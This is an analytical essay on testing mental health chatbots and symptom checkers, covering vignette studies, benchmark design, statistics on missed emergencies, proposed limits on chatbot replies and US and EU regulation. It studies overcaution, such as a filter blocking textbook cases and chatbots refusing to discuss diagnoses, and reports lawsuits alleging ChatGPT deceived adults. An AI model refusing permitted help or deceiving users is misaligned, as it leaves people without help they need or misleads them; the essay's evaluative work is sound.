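Emergency test cases can come from records of past mistakes. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) used reports to a Swedish health inspectorate about telephone advice that had harmed patients or could have done so. They turned 69 of 146 reports into vignettes, and seven physicians entered each one into a rule-based symptom checker. After exclusions, the checker's advice was correct in 91% of 390 results from 64 vignettes, and "safe", meaning correct or too urgent, in 94%.

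These figures are less impressive than they seem. The patient needed immediate care in about three quarters of the results, so a product that sent everyone to immediate care would have scored about 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. The researchers excluded very unusual cases, as well as 58 results in which a physician had entered symptoms incorrectly. They also based the reference labels on the same national triage guidelines as the product's rules, so the test mainly shows that the product follows those guidelines. At least one author worked for Platform24, the product's vendor.

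The approach is still useful because incident reports contain cases that trained staff have misjudged. It also exposed a questionable design choice. Under the guidelines, a child who is unusually thirsty or urinates a lot should be assessed within a few hours, but the product's developers had deliberately extended this to 24 hours if certain other symptoms were absent. All 14 results for the two cases of this kind were under-triage.

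### Who enters the case

*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the result depends on who enters the vignette. Groups of three testers entered the same 114 vignettes into the symptom checker Healthily, and each group had different instructions.

| Instructions to the testers | Kappa for triage advice | Vignettes with the same advice for all three testers |
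|---|---|---|
| Choose the main complaint freely | 0.51 | 48 (42%) |
| Use a prescribed main complaint | 0.66 | 68 (60%) |
| Use a prescribed main complaint and follow strict rules for other symptoms | 0.71 | 73 (64%) |

When three testers were free to choose the starting complaint, they all picked the same one, allowing for synonyms, in only 21 of the 114 vignettes. Even under the strictest rules, Healthily's first diagnosis was correct for 43.9% of the vignettes with one tester and 57.0% with another. An audit with a single tester can therefore make a product look several percentage points better or worse than it is. The researchers worked for Healthily, but this finding doesn't favor their product.

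An auditor can paste the whole case into a chatbot. This makes the test more consistent but removes a source of error in real use, since users in the British trial often left out important symptoms.

### Who decides what the right answer is

The 114 vignettes came from a set of 139 that the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners had written. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, gave all 139 to three independent general practitioners (GPs) without the College's answers. The doctors disagreed widely about urgency:

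| Label | College | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 22 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Primary care | 85 | 72 | 86 | 41 |
| Urgent care | 32 | 45 | 38 | 83 |

(GP 1 left three cases without a label.) The GPs disagreed with the College partly because they were given a different rule. The College based its label on the most likely diagnosis, while the researchers asked the GPs to go by the most serious one. If a patient's chest pain is probably indigestion but might be a heart attack, the two rules lead to different labels. But one GP called more than twice as many cases urgent as another did, even though all three had the same instructions.

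El-Osta and colleagues then combined the two sets of labels. Against the combined labels, Healthily's triage accuracy rose from 43.3% to 61.9%. They concluded that vignettes are largely unsuitable for comparing symptom checkers. The size of the rise in accuracy is doubtful, because the number of results without any triage advice also fell, from 127 to 14 out of 556, and new labels can't change whether a product gave advice. If results without advice are excluded, accuracy rises only from 56% to 63%.

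The study, which Healthily funded, also gives a wrong figure for unsafe advice, 28.6%. It adds two percentages with different denominators, 4.3% of the primary care results and 24.3% of the urgent ones. The correct figure from the counts is 48 of 556, or about 9%. The disagreement between the GPs is therefore better evidence than the change in Healthily's score that tests shouldn't rely on one or two doctors.

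Only seven of the 139 vignettes concerned mental health, and the College labelled none of them as urgent or as self-care. With those labels, the set can't show whether a product misses psychiatric emergencies or sends people to a doctor unnecessarily.

### The seven stages of SCARF

SCARF addresses these problems in order:

1. Define who will use the tool and for what decision. Collect cases that match those users. Two panels of physicians label the cases independently and then settle their differences.
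2. Try the cases on a few tools and remove any that do not help to separate good tools from poor ones. Keep at least 45.
3. Have at least two people enter every case under fixed rules, choosing "not sure" when the case lacks a detail. Count the result that most of them receive.
4. Sort the advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Report agreement between testers, accuracy overall and at each level, safety, the share of errors that are over-triage, and the share of cases for which the tool gave advice.
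5. Decide whether the tool is ready for tests with users. If not, developers can improve it and return to stage 3.
6. Test whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it.
7. Run a clinical trial with patients who have symptoms of their own.

Kopka and Feufel chose the minimum of 45 cases because one person can prepare and enter that many in a reasonable time. There is no agreed number. According to *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, earlier tests used between 3 and 400 cases, and those limited to one area, such as mental health, tended to use fewer. Kopka and Feufel also note that a test of diagnosis needs further measures.

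### Choosing cases for a psychiatric test

A psychiatric test needs a realistic set of cases and a separate set of emergencies. For the realistic set, researchers could recruit people who are about to ask a chatbot about their mental health, keep their messages with their consent, and give each person a structured diagnostic interview within a few days. The interview would supply a diagnosis that doesn't depend on what the person chose to write. Many participants would have no disorder, and most psychiatric tests so far have left such people out.

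The test set should also include enough people with health anxiety for testers to report their results separately. Some of them should have a disorder or need urgent care. Otherwise, a chatbot could score well by reassuring anyone who sounds anxious.

Researchers can't collect emergencies in the same way, because they would have to help the person at once. Incident reports and hospital records are a better source. The test should include emergencies in which people have stopped eating, are confused or can't look after their children, because the 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested mostly missed these but recognised suicidal emergencies.

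The panels that label the test cases should agree beforehand whether to go by the most likely explanation or the most serious one. They will still disagree on some cases. In the 15-chatbot test, clinicians agreed less on the two middle levels of urgency than on routine cases and emergencies. If a panel remains divided between two neighbouring levels, testers should accept either and report those cases separately.

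SCARF's second stage could do harm here because it removes a case if tools that get it right score no better on the whole test than tools that get it wrong. A very cautious chatbot can recognise every emergency and still have a low overall score, as several did in the 15-chatbot test. The emergencies that only cautious chatbots recognise would therefore be among the first cases removed. Researchers should keep every emergency that clinicians consider realistic, and use the statistics only to find badly written cases.

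### Letting the chatbot ask questions

A chatbot can ask about missing facts only if the test has answers ready. For each case, the researchers should write an opening message and a list of facts that the person reveals when asked. Two cases can share the same opening. Suppose a woman writes, "I've had panic attacks all week and can't face anything. Do I have panic disorder?" The hidden facts might be:

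| If the chatbot asks about | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | She eats normally | She has eaten almost nothing for five days |
| Sleep | About six hours a night | Hardly any for four nights |
| Suicidal thoughts | None | None |
| Safety at home | Her partner is with her and she feels safe | She is alone and doesn't feel able to stay safe |
| Correct advice | See a doctor within a week | Go to emergency care now |

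A chatbot that answers without asking questions will give both women much the same advice, so it can't be right about both. One that asks only about suicide will also miss the difference between them. The pair tests whether the chatbot asks the questions that matter, which a vignette that gives every detail up front can't do.

A language model can play the patient in these tests, but it may not behave like a real patient. *PSI-Bench* (2026) tested seven models as simulated patients with depression. Their replies were too long and varied too little from patient to patient, and their mood improved too quickly, which could make an emergency look less urgent than it is. Scripting the patient's answers in advance and using a model only to match each question to an answer is safer. People should also play some of the cases to check that the results are similar.

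For simulated users with health anxiety, the test script should continue after the chatbot answers correctly. The user could return the next day with the same worry, then with a harmless new detail, and the advice should stay the same. In some versions, the new detail should be a real danger sign, so that chatbots that dismiss repeated questions fail the test.

Each case also needs repeated runs. Chatbots usually repeat their advice when they get the same message again, but conversations can vary more because each question changes what follows. If a chatbot misses an emergency in one conversation out of 20, three runs have only a 14% chance of revealing it, and 20 runs have a 64% chance. Even if a run did reveal the failure, SCARF's majority vote would leave it out of the result. A user gets one conversation, so the test should report how often the advice was wrong across all runs.

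### Reporting each kind of error

SCARF's three levels are too coarse for psychiatry. In the 15-chatbot test, whenever a chatbot missed an emergency, it advised getting an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. SCARF would put this advice in the same category as an appointment next month. It would also count advice to see a doctor tomorrow as correct for someone who could wait several weeks. Kopka and Feufel suggest finer levels as an additional check, but a psychiatric test should use these levels for its main result.

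For each chatbot, researchers should publish a full table of the advice it gave at each level of urgency. "Safety" and the share of errors that are over-triage can't replace this table, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would do well on both. Replies that recommend help without saying how soon need their own category. Researchers should also score the reply a user would see, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the required answer format alone can change how many emergencies a chatbot appears to miss.

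Unlike SCARF, the realistic set also measures the share of people without a disorder who receive a diagnosis. If a chatbot wrongly diagnosed 30 of 300 such people, the share would be 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The researchers should calculate this share separately for people with health anxiety, who may describe their symptoms in more alarming terms.

### How many emergencies are enough?

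Suppose a chatbot recognises all 28 emergencies in a test, as seven did in the 15-chatbot test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it missed a share *p* of all such emergencies, its chance of getting 28 in a row right would be

(1 − *p*)²⁸

With a miss rate of 10%, this chance is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. A perfect score on 28 cases is therefore just about compatible with missing one emergency in ten. In general, the highest miss rate that remains plausible after *n* different cases without a miss, with 95% confidence, is

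1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Different emergencies, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes about 300 different emergency cases with no misses, or about 473 with one miss. If a test set meets SCARF's minimum with 45 cases, 15 of them emergencies, even a perfect score could not rule out a miss rate of 18%.

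Repeated runs do not reduce the number of cases needed. Running 28 emergencies ten times each gives 280 answers, but they show only how the chatbot handles those 28 situations. Similarly, 300 rewordings of the same few stories do not count as 300 cases. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the emergencies that users have. If none of the cases involves delirium, a perfect score does not show how the chatbot would handle it.

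Collecting emergencies separately also helps because they may be rare among ordinary users. If 3% of users had an emergency (an invented figure), researchers would need about 10,000 users to find 300 emergencies. They can instead measure misses on the emergency set and false alarms on the realistic set, and combine the two rates for any assumed share of emergencies.

### From test cases to weeks of use

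Researchers should set limits for both missed emergencies and false alarms before testing begins. If a chatbot fails and its developers try again, researchers should test it on new cases. SCARF lets developers retest in the same setting, but the chatbot may then improve only on the cases already used.

Keeping the vignettes secret helps to prevent this but makes results harder to check. Wallace and colleagues found that only two of the audits they reviewed had published their vignettes, and they called for open access. But published cases can end up in a language model's training data, and later audits often reuse them. About 90% of the vignettes in the 2022 test of red flags by Sutaria and colleagues came from earlier audits. A reasonable compromise is to publish some cases as examples and have an independent group hold the rest. In *Online Symptom Checkers*, Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues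 (2022) discuss third-party evaluation alongside 15 proposed requirements for vignette tests.

A chatbot that passes should then be tested with users, because good advice on written cases has not reliably led to better decisions. In a psychiatric version, participants would ask about their own concerns, and clinicians would interview them afterwards to judge what care they needed. A comparison group would use a search engine or whatever else they normally use. Clinicians would also have to watch for people in danger during the study and step in at once.

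The final trial should last for weeks, because a survey after each conversation would record the relief that reassurance brings but miss any increase in checking. It should measure anxiety right after a conversation and the next day, and also with a standard questionnaire at the start and after perhaps four and twelve weeks. With participants' consent, it should also record how often and how soon they return to the same worry.

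A simple two-group trial would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference in anxiety (0.3 standard deviations). It should recruit that many people with high health anxiety, because an average across all users could hide harm to them. A trial of this size could not show whether a chatbot prevents or causes suicide attempts, because they are too rare. Researchers would have to monitor attempts among many more users.

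### Do existing benchmarks meet these demands?

Each of the main mental health benchmarks for chatbots meets some of these demands, but none meets all of them. The 15-chatbot test measures errors in both directions at every level of urgency, but gives the chatbot one complete message. *K-Bench*, by Vowels and colleagues, allows whole conversations and keeps its cases private. Two other benchmarks also use simulated conversations: VERA-MH, which covers suicide risk (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026), and SIM-VAIL, which tests for harmful replies (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, 2026).

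| Benchmark | Cases | Length of conversation | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-chatbot test | 112 cases, including 28 emergencies | One message | How urgent the advice is |
| *K-Bench* | 200 cases, including 40 without risk | Up to 20 turns | How the chatbot recognises and explores risk, and how it supports the user |
| VERA-MH | 10 user profiles in 90 conversations | Up to 20 turns | How the chatbot detects and responds to suicide risk |
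| SIM-VAIL | 30 user profiles in 810 conversations | Up to 10 turns | Harmful replies at each turn |

The number of conversations can make a test seem larger than it is. SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations but used the same 30 profiles for each. VERA-MH's 90 conversations used only ten profiles. Neither test is large enough to show that a chatbot rarely fails.

*K-Bench* comes closest to the proposed design, but it has important gaps. Its 40 cases without risk may still include people with a disorder. A chatbot could tell all 40 people that they have depression, and *K-Bench* would not measure the error. Some conversations also reached the 20-turn limit before the chatbot had discussed treatment or a referral, and those items were left out of the scoring. The most important part of the advice may therefore be missing in the cases with several risks.

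The evidence that *K-Bench*'s simulated patients are realistic is also incomplete. Vowels and colleagues compared the patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a mental health chatbot, and found considerable overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only the simulated patients without risk and does not test whether the suicidal ones resemble real suicidal users.

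All four benchmarks use language models to write the user's messages, and none follows real people. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that *K-Bench* covers a single episode and does not measure whether anyone sought help or felt better. A chatbot could rank first on all four and still make people with health anxiety worse over a month of daily use.

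## What limits on chatbots would the evidence justify?

The evidence best supports two limits. A chatbot should ask about danger and missing facts before it advises, and it should check a disorder's formal criteria before naming it. Support for other limits is weaker, mostly because researchers have tested chatbots' answers but have rarely studied what happens to the people who read them.

| Limit | Error it should reduce | Error it may increase | Evidence |
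|---|---|---|---|
| Offer several explanations instead of one diagnosis | False diagnoses | Missed or delayed diagnoses | Indirect |
| Check formal criteria first | False diagnoses | Missed diagnoses | Good, but only on textbook cases |
| Ask questions before advising | Wrong diagnoses, over-triage and under-triage | Delay in an emergency | Moderate |
| Show crisis messages | Missed suicidal emergencies | False alarms and ignored warnings | Weak on whether people act on them |
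| Stop repeating reassurance | Repeated checking | Missed new symptoms | Weak |
| Set stricter rules for minors | Harmful advice to young people | Young people left without help | Mostly expert opinion |

### Several explanations instead of one label

Suppose a man writes that he has felt low and slept badly since his divorce a month ago. A chatbot could refuse to name any disorder, or it could reply that this might be an ordinary reaction to a loss, an adjustment disorder or depression, and that the answer depends on what other symptoms he has and whether he can still work and enjoy things.

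The second approach would correct a fault found in MentalBench, where the leading models usually chose only one disorder when two were plausible. But a bare list doesn't help much, because users in the British trial by Bean and colleagues were poor at choosing between the models' suggestions. Users also need the facts that would tell the conditions apart. The order may matter too, since one participant in the German interviews became confused when ChatGPT began with the worst possibilities. Starting with the most likely explanation, and including the possibility of no disorder, should frighten fewer people.

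Refusing to discuss possible diagnoses at all is harder to justify. Depression and anxiety disorders are common, so many people who suspect one are right, and knowing its name can help them find treatment. The best argument for refusing comes from advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that they agreed diagnosing depression requires ruling out physical illness and other disorders, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that they did not think AI could do this reliably. Their doubts are a good reason for chatbots to withhold a firm diagnosis, but don't justify refusing to discuss what the problem might be.

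### Checking the criteria before naming a disorder

Decision trees and self-checks both reduced false diagnoses when researchers ran the same textbook cases with and without them. In Sarma's test, the four models listed an average of 1.73 to 2.42 diagnoses per case. The self-check lowered the averages to between 1.57 and 1.89, close to the textbook's average of 1.54.

However, that self-check stops when only one diagnosis is left, so it can never conclude that a worried person who is well has no disorder. A consumer chatbot would need a further step that can rule out every diagnosis.

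If a criterion seems unmet only because the user left out a fact, the chatbot should ask for it. There is good evidence that checking criteria shortens long lists of diagnoses, but the evidence does not show how often checking would prevent a false diagnosis in a healthy person.

### Asking before advising

By asking questions, a chatbot can reduce the risk of both overstating and understating urgency, because users often leave out facts that may make a case more or less urgent. The models in *K-Bench* were weakest at exploring risk. Developers can improve a model's questioning through training, as the work with simulated psychiatric interviews showed.

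In the symptom checker audit by Ceney and colleagues, asking more questions was not associated with more accurate triage, and each question gives the user another chance to leave. A chatbot should therefore start with the few questions whose answers could change its advice, such as whether the person can stay safe tonight, is eating and drinking, and has someone with them. It can then ask about daily life and how long the symptoms have lasted.

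If the first message already describes an emergency, the chatbot should recommend emergency care before asking any questions. In less clear cases, its first reply should list the signs that mean the person should get help at once, because the person may never send a second message. A trial could test this rule by comparing the decisions people make when the chatbot has to ask questions with those they make when it can answer immediately.

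### Crisis messages

Developers can use a classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, to decide when to show a crisis message. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA's advisers that his team's therapy chatbot, Therabot, used one to detect a possible crisis and offer further help. During Therabot's trial, staff also reviewed every message and assessed the person's risk when necessary, which would hardly be feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

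A chatbot can reasonably show a crisis message even when the risk is low, since the user can ignore a phone number. But people often ignore frequent alerts, as Brooke Trainum of the APA noted at the same meeting.

A crisis message also has to appear reliably, and ChatGPT Health's banner did not in the Mount Sinai tests. A message triggered only by talk of suicide would miss most of the emergencies that the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric triage test got wrong. Chatbots should therefore show crisis messages in addition to advice on urgency, never in place of it. The tests recorded whether the messages appeared but not whether anyone called the number, so the messages' effect on safety is uncertain.

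### When someone keeps asking the same question

A chatbot could recognise when a user returns with the same worry, say that its answer has not changed, and suggest doing something other than checking again. The models of early 2026 were far from doing this by default in Wang's test, in which each model answered 360 messages from people seeking reassurance about their health, relationships, decisions or character.

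| Behaviour in the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Kept the person engaged in the worry | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Acknowledged uncertainty or its own limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Pointed out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Redirected the person towards coping | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

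GPT-5.4 scored all the replies, including its own, and the figures for excessive certainty may be too high. In one case, a 21-year-old with an intense fear of motor neurone disease asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease could not cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly gave that reassurance, but the scoring counted this as excessive certainty. Someone who asks such a question for the first time should get a clear answer.

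The limit should therefore apply only to repeated questions about unchanged symptoms. When the man with the twitching eyelid asks for the tenth time, the chatbot could point out that each answer seems to help only briefly. But if he mentions new weakness in his hand, it should reassess his symptoms. Otherwise the limit would increase under-triage among people who are already the most likely to be dismissed.

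The chatbot would also have to remember earlier conversations, which means storing sensitive information. Someone who felt rebuffed could simply open another chatbot.

The argument for this limit relies mainly on psychological theory, because Wang's test did not measure how the replies affected anyone's anxiety. That argument justifies testing the limit, but not requiring it by law.

### Separate rules for minors

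The FDA's advisers judged AI mental health devices much riskier for people aged 21 or under than for people over 21. They cited young people's developing brains, their varying maturity and the role of parents. For prescription devices, they wanted continuous oversight by clinicians and large trials in young people. They were strongly uncomfortable with products that young people could use without a clinician.

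Limits specific to minors rest on expert judgement, and there is little direct evidence for them. In a small test at Mainz using textbook cases, the symptom checker Ada did worse on child and adolescent cases than on adult ones. This supports caution about diagnosing minors more than it supports refusing to talk to them. Refusing could leave a teenager who is afraid to tell her parents about self-harm with no one else to ask that night.

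New York and California have focused on other dangers. New York's law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits 12 kinds of unsafe features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Providers must offer several ways to check a user's age, including at least one that does not require government identification.

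California passed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, as Levy also reports. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's new rules also limit chatbot sessions. A session limit might interrupt repeated checking, but it could also cut off a young person in danger unless crisis conversations are exempt.

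### The case against tight limits

People without good access to care have the most to lose when a chatbot refuses to help. In KFF's March 2026 poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insued adults to have used AI for mental health information or advice. Other people face long waits for care or fear that someone will find out they sought it. Advice to see a professional is little use to someone who has been on a waiting list for months. A better reply would also cover cheaper services, what to do in the meantime, and which changes in symptoms mean the person should not wait.

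The FDA's advisers agreed that an AI therapy device could widen access and shorten waits. Jacobson warned them against restricting such tools to prescription use, and reported that people who used Therabot in a randomised trial had strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms. But Therabot was built for therapy and staff monitored its conversations, so its results don't show that a general chatbot would help.

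Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Newsday that millions of people already use mental health chatbots and will not go back. She has a commercial interest, but she is probably right that a ban on one product would send many users to another.

Several of the FDA's advisers saw a different risk, that poorer patients might end up with chatbots while others see clinicians. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher who spoke at the meeting, also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a product's warnings. Both points support expanding human care, but they don't help people who cannot get it now.

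It is also unclear how much people lose when a chatbot withholds triage advice, since the chatbots in the 2024 British trial did not improve people's choice of care. The trial did not measure whether people felt comforted or found treatment, but claims about the benefits of chatbot advice need evidence as much as claims about its harms do.

Limits on how a chatbot answers are easier to justify than limits that stop it from answering, and crude filters are the hardest to defend. In Sarma's test, Google's filter blocked two of the 106 textbook cases even though the researchers had set filtering as low as they could.

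### What developers do now

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Many people use chatbots for diagnosis anyway, according to the Pew survey.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models requires them to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Companies that build products on Claude cannot turn this off. By default, Claude may suggest professional help when people discuss personal struggles, but users can ask it to stop if there are no signs of risk. This option reduces unwanted referrals, but it depends on Claude recognising risk from what the user chooses to mention.

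Sarma cites a large AI company's plan to automatically move conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. The evidence for this plan is mixed, because reasoning reduced false diagnoses in Sarma's test but did not, on average, improve how models handled risk in *K-Bench*.

Some smaller companies described other measures to the FDA's advisers. Slingshot AI repeatedly reminds users of its mental health app, Ash, that the app cannot diagnose them. Gray Sky AI has a licensed counsellor step in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Tom Maddox, one of the advisers, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and that regulators may have to restrict what such systems do. Counsellors are a stronger safeguard than reminders, but only if the company employs enough of them.

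### Medical-device law in Europe

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, regulators judge that intention by the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. Ada falls under the regulation because its maker offers it for assessing symptoms.

As adopted, the regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess such software before it goes on sale, although some older products have had extra time to comply.

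A general chatbot may give the same answer as a symptom checker for the same symptoms and still not be covered by the regulation, because its maker does not offer it for a medical purpose. Whether the law applies therefore depends more on what a company claims about its product than on how people use it.

### What the FDA has said

American law also starts from a product's intended use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that a product intended to diagnose or treat a condition is a medical device, while software that is intended to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease is not. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency has never reviewed.

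The FDA is more lenient than the EU about symptom checkers. Under its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest conditions and advise when to see a professional.

MedTech Dive reports that by autumn 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes free-form replies. It also notes that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. A pilot programme lets some companies collect data from patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

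At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its advisers about four increasingly ambitious uses of a chatbot for adults:

1. Treating people with diagnosed depression on a doctor's prescription
2. Treating people with diagnosed depression without a prescription
3. Diagnosing and treating depression in people without a diagnosis, with no clinician involved
4. Doing the same for several mental disorders

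The advisers judged the fourth use the riskiest and wanted a very high standard of evidence for it. Its diagnostic part is close to what people already ask of ChatGPT, but the meeting did not cover general chatbots.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Companies would first test the device on standard cases, then confirm the results with methods such as testing on real patient inputs or supervised use. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

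These are not yet rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The FDA is still preparing separate guidance on digital mental health devices. Its title in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* refers to evidence for treatment devices, so the guidance may not cover diagnosis.

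### State laws on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted seven American states with bans as of 10 November 2026. The laws differ considerably. The table draws on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app company. The table also includes Utah, which allows these chatbots under certain conditions.

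| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | May 2025 |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or doctor, or offer AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, including through AI | August 2025 |
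| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Maine | Companies may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 2026 |
| Colorado | Bans AI therapy chatbots and restricts therapists' use of AI | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave treatment decisions to AI | June 2026 (Moen) or January 2027 (Becker's) |

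Fines reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, but a separate state law has required companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol since January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Moen counts 12 such companion chatbot laws in 11 states.

It is less clear how the therapy laws apply when someone asks a general chatbot whether they have depression. Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that the Illinois law bars chatbots from diagnosing mental illness. In Nevada, the maker of a general chatbot could argue that it did not program the chatbot specifically for mental health care. Consumer protection laws may also apply. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

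A ban on calling a chatbot a therapist may stop people from trusting a qualification it doesn't have, but does not make the chatbot's advice more accurate. None of the rules in the table sets a maximum rate of missed emergencies or false diagnoses, so a company could comply with all of them without measuring either.
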